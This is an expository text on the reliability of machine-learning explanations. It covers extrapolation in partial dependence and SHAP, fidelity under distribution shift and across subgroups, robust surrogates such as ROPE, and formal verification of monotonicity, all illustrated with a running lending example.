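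Partial dependence plots have the same weakness, since they set one feature to a fixed value in every row. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) generated 200 points close to the line x2 = x1, with outcome x1 + x2². At x1 = 0.3, the real points have x2 close to 0.3, but the plot averages predictions over values of x2 from about 0 to 1. For a decision tree, the resulting curve was much too high at small values of x1. In a noisy version, Apley trained 50 neural networks on fresh samples. The networks predicted about as accurately as the noise allowed, yet many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

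SHAP values can go wrong in the same way, because they combine one row's values with values from other rows. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to house prices in Boston. The average price in the data was about 22.5, but for a house with a predicted price of 6.0, the SHAP value for the tax rate was 448. The calculation included combinations of feature values for which the model predicted prices as low as −1,000. Interaction terms multiply features together, so an unusual combination can produce an extreme prediction. Extrapolation had much less effect on a random forest, whose predictions are averages of prices in the training data.

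Correlated features are a reason to examine the inputs behind a ranking, though they don't guarantee that the ranking is wrong. Borgonovo and colleagues plot the distribution of the model's predictions on the shuffled rows beside the distribution on the real rows. A long extra tail shows that the method has given the model inputs for which its outputs make little sense. A SHAP value many times larger than the range of real predictions is another sign of this problem. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) point out in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that an evenly spaced grid can include unrealistic values even when features are independent. For example, if one income is far above all the others, most of the grid may fall in the empty space between it and the rest.

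### What it costs to keep the inputs realistic

One possible remedy for partial dependence is to average only over real rows with x1 close to 0.3. In Apley's example, the curve then shows roughly x1 + x1², because x2 rises along with x1 and its effect gets mixed in. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid this by taking differences within each row. If an interval runs from 0.3 to 0.4, the difference for a row with a given x2 is

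(0.4 + x2²) − (0.3 + x2²) = 0.1

The contribution of x2 cancels, and the ALE curves in Apley's tests came close to the true effects. A partial dependence plot for one feature with 50 grid points needs 25 times as many model runs as an ALE curve.

The main drawback of ALE is that the curve depends on how features move together in the reference data. Suppose the model computes x1·x2, and both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. Apley shows that the ALE curve for x1 is ρ(x1² − 1), while the partial dependence curve is flat at zero. If the correlation changes from 0.8 to −0.8, the ALE curve flips from a U shape to an upside-down U, even though the model has not changed. Apley cautions against reading either curve without a plot of the interaction.

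A similar remedy for permutation importance is to draw a feature's new values from its distribution given the other features. This requires a second model to predict the feature from the others, and that model's errors carry over into the ranking. The score's meaning also changes. A low score doesn't show that the model ignores a feature, because another feature may already supply the same information. When Borgonovo and colleagues calculated correct scores for the ten-feature formula, raising the correlation between x1 and x2 to 0.9 cut the score of each from 0.167 to 0.033, although their coefficients stayed at 1.

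Hooker and Mentch also suggest removing or shuffling a feature and then retraining. This avoids extrapolation but requires training at least one extra model for each feature. The score also measures how well a retrained model performs without the feature, which is a drawback for someone who wants to know how the deployed model behaves.

For SHAP, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two versions. The interventional version measures how the prediction changes when we force a feature to a baseline value. The conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes when we observe the feature's value, so it respects correlations. But it can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) illustrates this with a model that simply outputs x1. Both features are 0 or 1, and x2 equals x1 with some probability,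 say 90%. The average output is 0.5. For an input with x1 = x2 = 1, learning x2 first raises the expected output to 0.9, and learning x1 then raises it to 1. If x1 comes first, x2 adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives

- x1: ½ · (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.3
- x2: ½ · (0.4 + 0) = 0.2

The unused feature gets 40% of the credit. Unused features can also get credit on real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality without using body mass index. Conditional SHAP values still gave body mass index some importance because it is correlated with waist circumference and other features that the model uses.

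Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the question. In a test with LendingClub loans, they set each applicant's top-ranked features to average values. The model's predicted default risk fell much further when they used the interventional ranking than when they used the conditional one. In a test with gene data, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40 than the interventional ranking did. Someone deciding whether to rely on a deployed model usually wants to know what that model does, which is the kind of question the loan test addresses.

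For the same reason, "please stop permuting features" is too strong as general advice. Molnar and colleagues note that running a model outside the data distribution can be the right choice when the aim is to learn how sensitive it is there. The query with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 was impossible under the reference data, but it showed which feature the model used. Such a query misleads when people average it into a score and treat the score as a description of ordinary inputs. Anyone who reports an importance ranking should say whether the method kept features together as they occur in the data, and what the model predicted for any unrealistic rows.

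### Wrong about the model, wrong about the world

People often say "the explanation failed" when the explanation misdescribes the model, the model is wrong about the world, or both. Measuring the explanation's fidelity to the model and the model's accuracy separately shows which of these has happened.

| Example | Does the explanation match the model? | Does the model match the world? | What needs fixing |
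|---|---|---|---|
| Lending model above z = 3, if most incomes that high are typing errors | No | Yes, a lower score is sensible | The summary |
| Pneumonia model, for asthma patients whom the hospital sends home | Yes | No | The model |
| Model that uses x2, after x1 and x2 become independent | In 50% of cases | In 50% of cases | Both |

The last row depends on how Lakkaraju and colleagues define the true outcome, which is 1 when x1 ≥ 0. After the features become independent, the explanation still predicts the true outcome every time, while the model is right only half the time. A domain expert who reviewed the explanation would find nothing wrong with it and might approve the model. Agreement between an explanation and expert knowledge is evidence about the model only if the explanation also matches the model on the inputs that matter.

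In the pneumonia example, the additive model's curves are the model itself, so they describe it exactly, and better fidelity would not have helped. Researchers could see from the curves that something was wrong. A summary that omitted asthma would have hidden the problem without changing the predictions.

Two explanations can seem to conflict even though neither is wrong. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 noise features that were unrelated to the outcome. Average SHAP values showed that the model used the features, but permutation importance on test data showed that none of them helped it predict the outcome. Both results were correct because the model had overfitted to the noise.

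Measuring accuracy, unlike fidelity, requires knowing the true outcomes. For the asthma patients, the hospital would learn those outcomes only after it had sent some of them home.

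## Testing and refitting the explanation on shifted data

A lender can't yet run its model on next year's applicants, but it can imitate some of the ways they might differ from past ones. It can hold out a whole branch, a recent period or one end of a feature's range, build an explanation from the other rows, and check whether the explanation still matches the model on the held-out rows. This is a harder test than a random split, where the held-out rows come from the same population as the rows used to build the explanation.

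### Holding out groups, periods and tails

For the lender, the procedure could look like this:

1. List the shifts that could plausibly happen after deployment, such as a new branch, a recession or an influx of high earners.
2. For each shift, find past rows that resemble it and set them aside: all applications from one branch, the latest six months, or the top tenth of incomes.
3. Build the explanation from the remaining rows, using the same method as for the explanation that people will rely on.
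4. Run the model and the explanation on the rows set aside, and count the disagreements.
5. Report the fidelity and the number of cases for every slice, with the worst slice first.

A random sample of 1,000 applicants has a 26% chance of including nobody with income (z) above 3, where the lending summary fails. If the analyst instead samples 1,000 applicants from the top tenth of incomes, about 13 should have z above 3, and the chance of finding none is roughly one in 800,000. The second test needs no more model runs, but the lender needs about 10,000 past applications to find 1,000 in the top tenth.

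The lender may have trained the model on the rows that the analyst sets aside. Those rows are then new to the explanation but not to the model, which may behave more erratically on applicants outside its training data. To approximate a test on such applicants, the analyst can retrain a copy of the model without the rows. The result describes the copy, so it is evidence about how this type of model and explanation perform on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't replace a test of the deployed model.

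Slices are often small, and the worst of several will look bad partly by chance. Suppose the analyst tests eight slices of 200 applicants each and wants all eight bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence. Dividing δ = 0.05 by 8 in Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(160)/400), or about 11 percentage points, so a slice with 95% measured fidelity supports a lower bound of only about 84%. If the lender later rebuilds the explanation from all the rows, these figures apply only to the earlier version.

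### When one group fares much worse

An explanation can be much worse for one group even without any shift. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured the largest shortfall from the average:

maximum gap = max over groups j of (overall fidelity − fidelity in group j)

Researchers trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each of four datasets, then imitated each model with two surrogates, a small decision tree and an additive model. In 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset, model and surrogate, fidelity for the worst-served group, defined by sex or race, was less than 4 percentage points below average. The other two combinations involved a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. Fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 13.5 points below average with the additive model and 11.5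 points below with the tree. If that group made up a larger share of future students, overall fidelity would fall even if the surrogate matched the network as well as before within each group.

The worst-served group was not always the smallest one, so an analyst who checks only minorities can miss it.

A fidelity gap also matters to anyone who uses the explanation to judge whether the model treats groups equally. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, for two groups,

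explanation's approval gap − model's approval gap = average error in group 1 − average error in group 2

where the error is the explanation's output minus the model's. Suppose the model approves 60% of group 1 and 45% of group 2, while the rule list approves 59% and 52%. The average errors are −1 and +7 points. The rule list therefore shows an approval gap of 7 points when the real gap is 15. If group 2 is small, this could happen even though overall fidelity is high.

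Refitting the trees on data with equal numbers from each group did not reliably narrow the gaps, and in one case it widened the gap substantially. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) traces lower explanation quality for some groups to bias in the model or to assumptions built into the explanation method, so more data may not be enough.

### Searching for groups nobody listed

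Balagopalan and colleagues didn't test combinations such as race and sex together, because the samples would have been too small. But they can matter. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied significantly across combinations of age and race, and looking at age and race separately did not reveal this.

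Their method doesn't need a list of groups. The analyst chooses some attributes Z, such as age and occupation, and a minimum group size α, such as 5% of the population. The method then estimates the average error in the worst group of at least that size:

W(α) = average of μ(Z) over the α share of people with the highest μ(Z)

Here μ(Z) is the expected error for people with attributes Z. The method is designed for prediction errors, but the same calculation works for disagreement between an explanation and a model, because that is also a number computed for each case.

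Suppose the lender's rule list disagrees with the model on 5% of applicants overall, made up as follows:

| Share of applicants | Disagreement within that share |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 75% | 1.6% |

Then W(5%) is 40%. For groups that make up at least a fifth of applicants, the worst case is (5 × 40% + 15 × 9%)/20, or about 17%. The lender can also calculate how large a group must be to guarantee that its disagreement stays below 10%. Here the group must include about 40% of applicants, a poor result for an explanation with 95% average fidelity.

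These figures also apply to some future populations. If no kind of applicant becomes more than 20 times as common, and applicants of each kind are otherwise like those in the past, disagreement stays at or below W(5%). The simpler M-fold bound would give 20 × 5%, or 100%, because it allows for every new applicant being an exception. If the exceptions depend on an attribute the analyst left out of Z, the method averages over them and may report too low a figure.

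In practice μ(Z) is unknown, so Li, Namkoong and Xia split the data and train a second model on one part to predict the error from Z. They use this model to select the share of the other part with the highest predicted error, then correct the estimate using the errors observed in that share. For the warfarin data, they set the share at 5% because the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up about that proportion.

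An earlier method, from *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020), lets the tester fix some features while others shift. For example, the tester could search for the worst change in job tenure among people with a given income, without changing how many people have each income. This is useful when the lender expects one particular change. However, Li, Namkoong and Xia argue that the proof behind the method's estimator is wrong, so its error bars may be unreliable.

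All these searches reweight people who are already in the data. They can't find a group that the reference population doesn't contain.

### Fidelity can hold steady while the model gets worse

Even if the explanation passes every test, the model may be performing poorly on the new inputs, as an experiment on house prices shows.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network to predict prices in the California Housing dataset and a linear surrogate to imitate the network. The training data covered the middle 80% of incomes. Eshbaugh tested both models on that range and on the lowest and highest tenths. The fit in the table is the surrogate's R² against the network's predictions. The errors are root mean squared errors against the true prices, so lower is better.

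| Incomes | Surrogate's fit to the network | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

On the highest incomes, the surrogate fitted the network about as well as before, but the network's error was nearly 80% larger. The surrogate now predicted prices better than the network did. Someone who monitored only fidelity would have missed the increase in the network's error.

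The reverse happened for the lowest incomes, where the explanation's fit to the network dropped by more than half while the network's error rose by only about 6%. A fall in fidelity is therefore a reason to stop relying on the explanation, but not by itself a reason to stop relying on the model.

Eshbaugh attributes the drop at low incomes to nonlinear behaviour in the network. A low R² can also arise if the network's predictions vary little within a slice, because R² divides the squared gap by that variation:

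R² = 1 − (average squared gap) / (variance of the model's outputs)

An average squared gap of 0.1 gives an R² of 0.98 when the variance is 4.99, as in the lending model, but only 0.5 when the variance is 0.2. An analyst who compares slices should therefore report the gap as well as R². *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* reports both kinds of score for its local surrogates, and both show the weak region close to the explained inputs.

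Even without a shift, a surrogate can match a model closely and still be much less accurate than the model. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's network had an R² of 0.87 against the true costs. A linear surrogate fitted the network with an R² of 0.92 but reached only 0.67 on the true costs, below the 0.78 of a linear model trained directly on them. The surrogate reproduced most of the network's behaviour but missed the part that made the network more accurate than a linear model.

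### Refitting for the worst shift

If an explanation fails a shift test, the analyst can build another that accounts for the shift. An early example is ROPE ("robust post hoc explanations"), a method from Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2020. ROPE is designed to minimise the surrogate's disagreement with the model under the worst of a set of shifts, whereas an ordinary surrogate minimises average disagreement on the reference data.

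Let B be the model, E the explanation and ℓ a penalty for disagreement between them. A shift δ moves every input by the same amount, for instance by adding one standard deviation to everyone's income. If Δ is the set of allowed shifts, the objective is

choose E to minimise: max over δ in Δ of [ average over x of ℓ(E(x + δ), B(x + δ)) ]

Finding the worst shift for the whole population can be intractable, so ROPE minimises an upper bound instead:

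max over δ of [ average over x of ℓ ] ≤ average over x of [ max over δ of ℓ ]

On the right-hand side, each applicant gets their own worst shift. Suppose the explanation fails for some applicants if their income rises and for others if it falls. No single shift can produce both failures, but the right-hand side includes both, so the bound is cautious. It also covers more than the original objective, including any new population we could produce by shifting each applicant separately within the allowed limits. Unlike a single shift applied to everyone, these separate shifts can change how features are correlated.

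Lakkaraju and colleagues allow shifts that change a few features by a limited amount. The first version of the rule is that at most s₀ features may change, each by no more than δmax. This is awkward to optimise, so they replace it with a slightly looser rule:

Σ|δᵢ| ≤ s₀, and |δᵢ| ≤ δmax for every feature i

The choice limits the error in claims such as "higher income raises the score". Suppose the explanation and the model both output numbers, and the right-hand side of the bound is at most ε. If we change one feature by an allowed amount, the change the explanation predicts differs from the change in the model's output by at most 2ε on average. Ordinary fidelity gives no such limit, since an explanation can have 100% fidelity while using the wrong one of two correlated features.

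To fit a linear explanation, ROPE goes through many rows. For each one, it estimates which allowed change to the row would make the explanation fit worst, then adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error on the changed row. For a set of if-then rules, it samples several allowed changes to each row and counts a rule as wrong if the rule fails for any of them. Both versions only approximate the worst change, so neither gives a proven limit on the error.

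### What ROPE gained, and what it cost

The main test used three datasets, each with two natural subgroups. The datasets covered 31,000 defendants on bail in two US states, 19,000 students in two school districts, and 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. Lakkaraju and colleagues built explanations of a five-layer neural network from one subgroup and tested them on the other. They compared ROPE with the rule-based MUSE and with sets of local explanations from SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a small linear model around a single input. Each cell in this table gives fidelity on the subgroup used to build the explanation, then on the other subgroup.

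| Explanation | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, several logistic models | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
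| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

Fidelity fell by 21–23% of its starting value for MUSE, 12–19% for LIME and SHAP, and 0–7% for ROPE. When the researchers repeated the test on three other types of model, it fell by 14–25% for MUSE and 1–4% for ROPE.

The percentage drop makes the single logistic model look better than it is. On the bail data it lost only 3% of its fidelity, but it started at 0.61, compared with 0.79 for LIME. After the shift its fidelity was 0.59, the same as MUSE's and lower than LIME's. An explanation that was equally poor everywhere would have a drop of zero. For anyone relying on an explanation in the new state, the fidelity after the shift (the second number in each cell) matters more than the drop.

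The versions with several parts avoided this loss. They divide the data into clusters and fit one logistic model or rule set to each, and a new case gets the explanation of the nearest cluster. The several-part rule sets had the highest fidelity in every column, both before and after the shift. They are also longer, and a reader has to understand several small explanations and know which one applies. LIME and SHAP used the same number of parts, so size doesn't explain why their fidelity was lower.

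In another test, Lakkaraju and colleagues chose a logistic regression as the model to explain, so they knew the correct coefficients. They trained it on one bail subgroup and built explanations from the other. The distance from the correct coefficients was 2.69 for a single ROPE model, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME. This is some evidence that ROPE's advantage goes beyond matching outputs.

The real-world evidence covers only one pair of subgroups per dataset. The researchers also varied the size of the shift in synthetic data. When they changed the correlations between features, ROPE's fidelity fell by less than 10%, while MUSE's fell the most. When they shifted the average of each feature, LIME and SHAP came closer to ROPE. But the labels in the synthetic data were random, so the network had no real pattern to learn and may behave differently from a useful model.

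### Robust to which shifts?

ROPE's protection depends on the set Δ, which somebody chooses before seeing the new data. The lending summary 2z + t shows how much the choice matters. The gap between the summary and the model is 3·max(0, z − 3), and its average size grows as incomes rise:

| Rise in everyone's income (standard deviations) | Average gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
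| 3 | 1.2 |

If δmax is 1, the summary looks robust, and refitting would barely change it. But the same summary is badly wrong after a rise of 3, and the lender could not tell this from the result for δmax = 1.

If Δ is very large, an explanation with few parts can fit unusual applicants better only by fitting ordinary ones worse. A single straight line that fits the lending model reasonably well up to z = 6 must fit it less well near the average, where nearly all applicants are. Large shifts also produce unrealistic inputs, and some of the few rules in an explanation fitted to them may cover only people who will never apply. The analyst therefore still needs to know something about which shifts are plausible, and history is an imperfect guide to that.

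Some changes fall outside Δ no matter how large it is. ROPE assumes that the model B stays the same, so its results no longer apply once the lender retrains B. ROPE also does not cover new features, such as a field added to next year's application form.

The more recent *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (2026) considers a manufacturer that must choose a product's sensors before knowing where customers will use it. The manufacturer specifies how much more or less common each kind of input might become, and the paper's method discards only features that it can prove unnecessary throughout that range. For a lender, this would support a claim such as "no model of this type would need postcode, for any population within these limits". The claim applies to models trained for those populations, and not necessarily to the model already deployed.

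### Changing the model instead

The problem may lie in the model as well as in the explanation. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) studied models that identify animals in camera-trap photographs from four locations. They explained each prediction with a heat map of the parts of the photograph that drove it. To score a heat map, they started with a blurred photograph, restored its pixels in the map's order of importance, and tracked how quickly the model's confidence in the correct animal rose.

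With ordinary training, this score averaged 0.778 at locations in the training data and 0.584 at one left out of training. Some heat maps highlighted tree branches even when the model named the animal correctly, so correct predictions at a new location didn't show that the model relied on the animal.

Their remedy, Distributionally Robust Explanations (DRE), changes how the model is trained. DRE blends two photographs of the same kind of animal from different locations, and blends their heat maps in the same proportions. It then penalises the model if its heat map for the blended photograph differs from the blended heat map. A second penalty favours maps that highlight few pixels, because a model whose maps highlighted everything equally would avoid the first penalty.

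At locations left out of training, DRE raised the heat-map score from 0.584 to 0.644 and accuracy from 46.1% to 53.0%. The improved heat-map score is still well below the 0.778 that ordinary training achieved at familiar locations. In a separate task, predicting how much land is urban, the researchers compared each model's explanations with those of models that experts had checked. In regions left out of training, DRE raised the similarity from −0.113 to 0.471, on a scale from −1 to 1. Since DRE produces a different model, a lender that used a similar method would have to discard its old summary and test a new one.

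One of the paper's side experiments suggests that consistency alone is not enough to judge such methods, because consistent explanations can still be wrong. On a second set of photographs, the researchers removed the blending penalty and kept only the one that favours small maps. The maps became far more consistent across sources, with an inconsistency score of 0.364, compared with 0.773 for full DRE and 1.000 for ordinary training. But the heat-map score fell from 0.758 with ordinary training to 0.698, and accuracy fell from 74.6% to 71.2%.

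The same caution applies to ERI-D, a score proposed in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026). It equals 1 when the average explanation stays the same after the population shifts, so a method that returned an identical feature ranking for every model would score 1. Sometimes the average should change, as income's average SHAP value does in the lending model when the lender recomputes it for the staff of a single employer.

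Other recent work changes the explanation method instead of the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that existing methods for selecting the most important parts of an image did poorly on shifted images. Its method estimates uncertainty by slightly varying the model's weights, and uses that estimate when selecting parts. This narrowed the gap between shifted and familiar images, and also improved fidelity on the familiar ones.

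For explanations built from a network's internal activity, *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a limit on how far a shift can move the main directions of that activity:

movement ≤ (2/γ) × size of the change in the activity's second moments

The second moments record how strongly the internal values vary and how they vary together. The number γ measures how clearly the main directions stand out from the rest in the original data. An analyst can compute the limit from new inputs without knowing any true outcomes. A large limit allows for a large movement but doesn't show that one has happened.

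*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) deals with networks that take graphs as input, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. Explanation methods often put weights on a graph's connections, which creates inputs unlike the training data. The paper trains a surrogate that can handle weighted graphs, then checks that it agrees with the original network on ordinary, unweighted ones. That check can't show whether the two agree on weighted graphs. If the surrogate behaves more sensibly on weighted graphs than the original does, explanations based on it may partly describe behavior that the original network doesn't have.

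## Proving that an explanation holds over a stated range

A clean test on 1,000 applicants leaves room for exceptions, and so does a clean test on a million. To rule exceptions out, the analyst needs a proof that the explanation holds for every input in a stated set, including combinations of values that no past applicant has had. For "higher income raises the score", the claim to prove is

for every tenure t and all incomes z < z′ in the range: score(z, t) < score(z′, t)

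In the lending model, this claim is true for incomes between −3 and 3. The term that bends the curve is zero there, so raising income from z to z′ always adds 2(z′ − z) points. The claim is false if the range extends to 6, because the score drops from z = 5 to z = 6.

### How a verifier looks for a counterexample

Most models have too many terms to check by hand, so analysts use a program called a verifier. It searches for a counterexample, here a pair of applicants who differ only in income but whose higher earner doesn't get the higher score. If the verifier establishes that no such pair exists, it has proved the claim. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) sets up this search for neural networks by joining two copies of the network, one for each member of the pair.

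Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output max(0, u), where u is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. A ReLU is a straight line on each side of u = 0. The lending model has one, with u = z − 3. A common method called branch and bound would handle it like this:

1. Work out the possible values of u. For incomes from −3 to 3, u lies between −6 and 0, so the unit always outputs zero. The model is then a straight line with slope 2, and the proof is finished.
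2. If u can have either sign, split the problem. For incomes from −3 to 6, u lies between −6 and 3, so the verifier treats incomes below 3 and above 3 separately.
3. Solve each part. The slope is 2 below z = 3 and −1 above it, so any two incomes between 3 and 6 give a counterexample.

Splitting 50 undecided units could produce 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how verifiers tighten the bounds after each split to limit this growth. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that visits each region where the network is linear and checks the sign of the slope, which also shows where the claim fails. The lender would learn that its claim holds up to z = 3, which is more useful than knowing only that the claim is false.

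Anyone can check a counterexample by running the model twice, but proving that none exists can be very hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies the monotonicity check for ReLU networks as co-NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every such network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The 2025 paper proves the same for the kind of if-then rules that analysts extract from networks. These are worst-case results, and verifiers often succeed on particular models.

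### Exceptions that tests and plots miss

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, studied models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways, for example towards a riverbank. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, with four features for each site: groundwater depth, slope, strength of shaking, and distance to the nearest bank or other drop. One model, trained with XGBoost, adds up the outputs of 100 decision trees. Each tree is a set of if-then-else statements, so Kumar could translate the model into a formula for an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once.

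One of Kumar's rules was that the model should never predict sliding at locations more than 2.5 km from a drop when shaking is weak. There were no exceptions in a grid of 1.6 billion test points, about 33 million of which met the rule's conditions. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The exceptions were all at distances between 2.500 and 2.505 km, a range narrower than the grid's spacing.

This refutes the rule, but it doesn't show that the exceptions matter. They lie within five metres of a threshold that Kumar chose, and the model gave the counterexample only a 54% probability of sliding. The analyst still has to measure how common exceptions are, because a solver's counterexample doesn't show this. A slightly weaker rule, such as one for sites more than 2.6 km away, might be provable.

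In a more serious counterexample, the model gave a 91% probability of sliding at a site with groundwater at 5.65 m, though it should not predict sliding where groundwater is deeper than 5 m. The SHAP values for this prediction ranked groundwater depth last of the four features. An engineer who read them would have seen strong shaking and a steep slope, and might have found the prediction reasonable.

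Plots that vary one feature at a time can also be misleading. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict reoffending from 13 features, including four counts of past offences. For one person, plots showed the predicted risk rising with each of the four counts when the others stayed fixed. But the researchers found a combination of lower counts, not covered by any of the plots, that gave the same person a higher predicted risk.

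### Three ways to get a proof, and what they cost

The analyst can check a model that someone has already trained. This leaves the model unchanged, and the costs are computing time and the possibility that the claim turns out to be false. Liu and colleagues look for the smallest slope anywhere in the range:

U = min over all inputs x in the range of ∂f/∂xⱼ

If U is zero or more, the output never falls as feature j rises. In the lending model, U is 2 for incomes up to 3 and −1 for incomes up to 6. For networks with 100 units in the first of two layers, calculating U took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. Calculating it exactly becomes impractical at around 1,000 units, but the solver can stop early with a lower bound on U, and a lower bound of zero is enough to prove that the output never falls.

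A model's structure sometimes allows a faster proof. Kumar needed 480 seconds to prove directly that one version of the tree model never predicts less risk for stronger shaking. Checking the 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds. This is sufficient because the model adds the trees' outputs, and the sum can't fall if no tree's output falls. The separate checks can't refute a claim, since a fall in one tree might be offset by a rise in another.

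Developers can instead build the property into the model during training. XGBoost has an option that forces the output to move in only one direction as a chosen feature rises. Liu and colleagues penalise slopes in the wrong direction, then run the verifier. Each time the network fails, they retrain it with a penalty ten times larger, until it passes. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) uses a solver to find the pair of inputs that most violates the rule.

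The accuracy lost to such constraints varies. On LendingClub loans, the networks that Liu and colleagues trained predicted defaults with 65.2% accuracy under constraints on five features, including annual income. Six other methods scored between 62.1% and 65.1%. All the methods were monotonic, so this comparison doesn't measure the accuracy lost to the constraints, but Kumar's results do. In the table, the additive model is an explainable boosting machine, with curves and pair terms like those of the pneumonia model.

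| Model | Test accuracy | Rules proved, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no constraints | 82.5% | 0 |
| XGBoost, constraints on three features | 69.3% | 1 |
| Additive model, no constraints | 80.1% | 0 |
| Additive model, constraint on shaking | 70.5% | 1 |
| Additive model, constraints on all four features | 67.2% | 3 |

About 58% of the sites did not slide, so a model that always predicted "no sliding" would be right that often. The constraints removed more than half of XGBoost's advantage over that baseline. However, the test sites came from the same earthquake as the training sites, so the unconstrained model may have gained some of its accuracy from patterns specific to Christchurch. If so, the constraints could reduce accuracy less elsewhere.

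A monotonic constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not the level of the output, so it couldn't guarantee the rule about deep groundwater. Even the most constrained model narrowly violated that rule, with a probability of 50.3% at a depth of 5.003 m.

The remaining option is to use a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. The additive model was only 2.4 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost, and people can read its curves. But a readable model can still break the rules. The unconstrained version broke all four, and its curve for shaking had 272 segments that sloped the wrong way. It was also slower to check because its pair terms made the formula long, and the solver took 1,331 seconds to refute the rule about distance. Without pair terms, anyone could read the direction of each effect from its curve.

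A lender with a model already in use would naturally start by checking it. If the claim fails above z = 3, the lender can limit the explanation to lower incomes. It can also cap income at 3 before the model runs, which changes the score to 2·min(z, 3) + t, so the score never falls as income rises. This needs no retraining, but an applicant with z = 6 now gets a score of 6 + t instead of 3 + t, and the lender has to decide whether that is better.

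### Explanations that hold with a stated probability

Some formal explanations list the features that determine a decision. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 0. A set of features is a sufficient explanation in the strict sense if any two applicants who match on those features get the same decision. Income alone is not sufficient, because two applicants with average income get different decisions if one has long tenure and the other short. *Unifying Formal Explanations* points out that a strictly sufficient explanation must include every feature that can ever change a decision, which may be all of them.

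Probabilistic explanations relax this. For a set of features K, we draw an applicant x from a population, then draw another applicant x′ who matches x on K, and ask how often the model treats them alike:

relevance of K = P( f(x) = f(x′) )

Among the lender's usual applicants, the relevance of income is about 80% and that of tenure is about 56%. Among the single employer's staff from the SHAP example, whose incomes vary less, the relevance of income is about 63% and that of tenure is about 71%. The best one-feature explanation therefore changes from income to tenure, although the model is the same. Even an exactly calculated relevance describes only one population, whereas a proof of monotonicity holds for any mix of applicants within its range.

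### Which problems a computer can solve in reasonable time

*Unifying Formal Explanations* shows that probabilistic explanations can be easier to find for a whole model than for one case. The method starts with all the features and drops them one at a time, as long as relevance stays above a chosen level. This works because adding a feature never lowers the global relevance, though it can lower the relevance for a single case. For example, the lender approves an applicant with z = 1 and t = −1.5, whose score is 0.5. The chance of approval is about 50% if we know nothing about an applicant, but it drops to about 23% if we know only that t = −1.5.

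| Task | Assumptions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a network is monotonic for every input | ReLU network, exact arithmetic | No polynomial-time method unless P = NP |
| Find a global set of features from which nothing can be dropped | Any model that runs in polynomial time; the population is a fixed dataset | Polynomial time |
| Find such a set for one case | Neural network or tree ensemble; the population is a fixed dataset | No polynomial-time method unless P = NP |
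| Find a nearly best global set of at most k features | Yes/no decisions; independent features with finitely many values, all of them possible | Polynomial in the number of features for fixed k and accuracy, but exponential in k |

A set of features from which none can be dropped may not be the smallest such set or the only one, so two analysts could report different features and both be correct. For some models, the number of these sets grows exponentially with the number of features.

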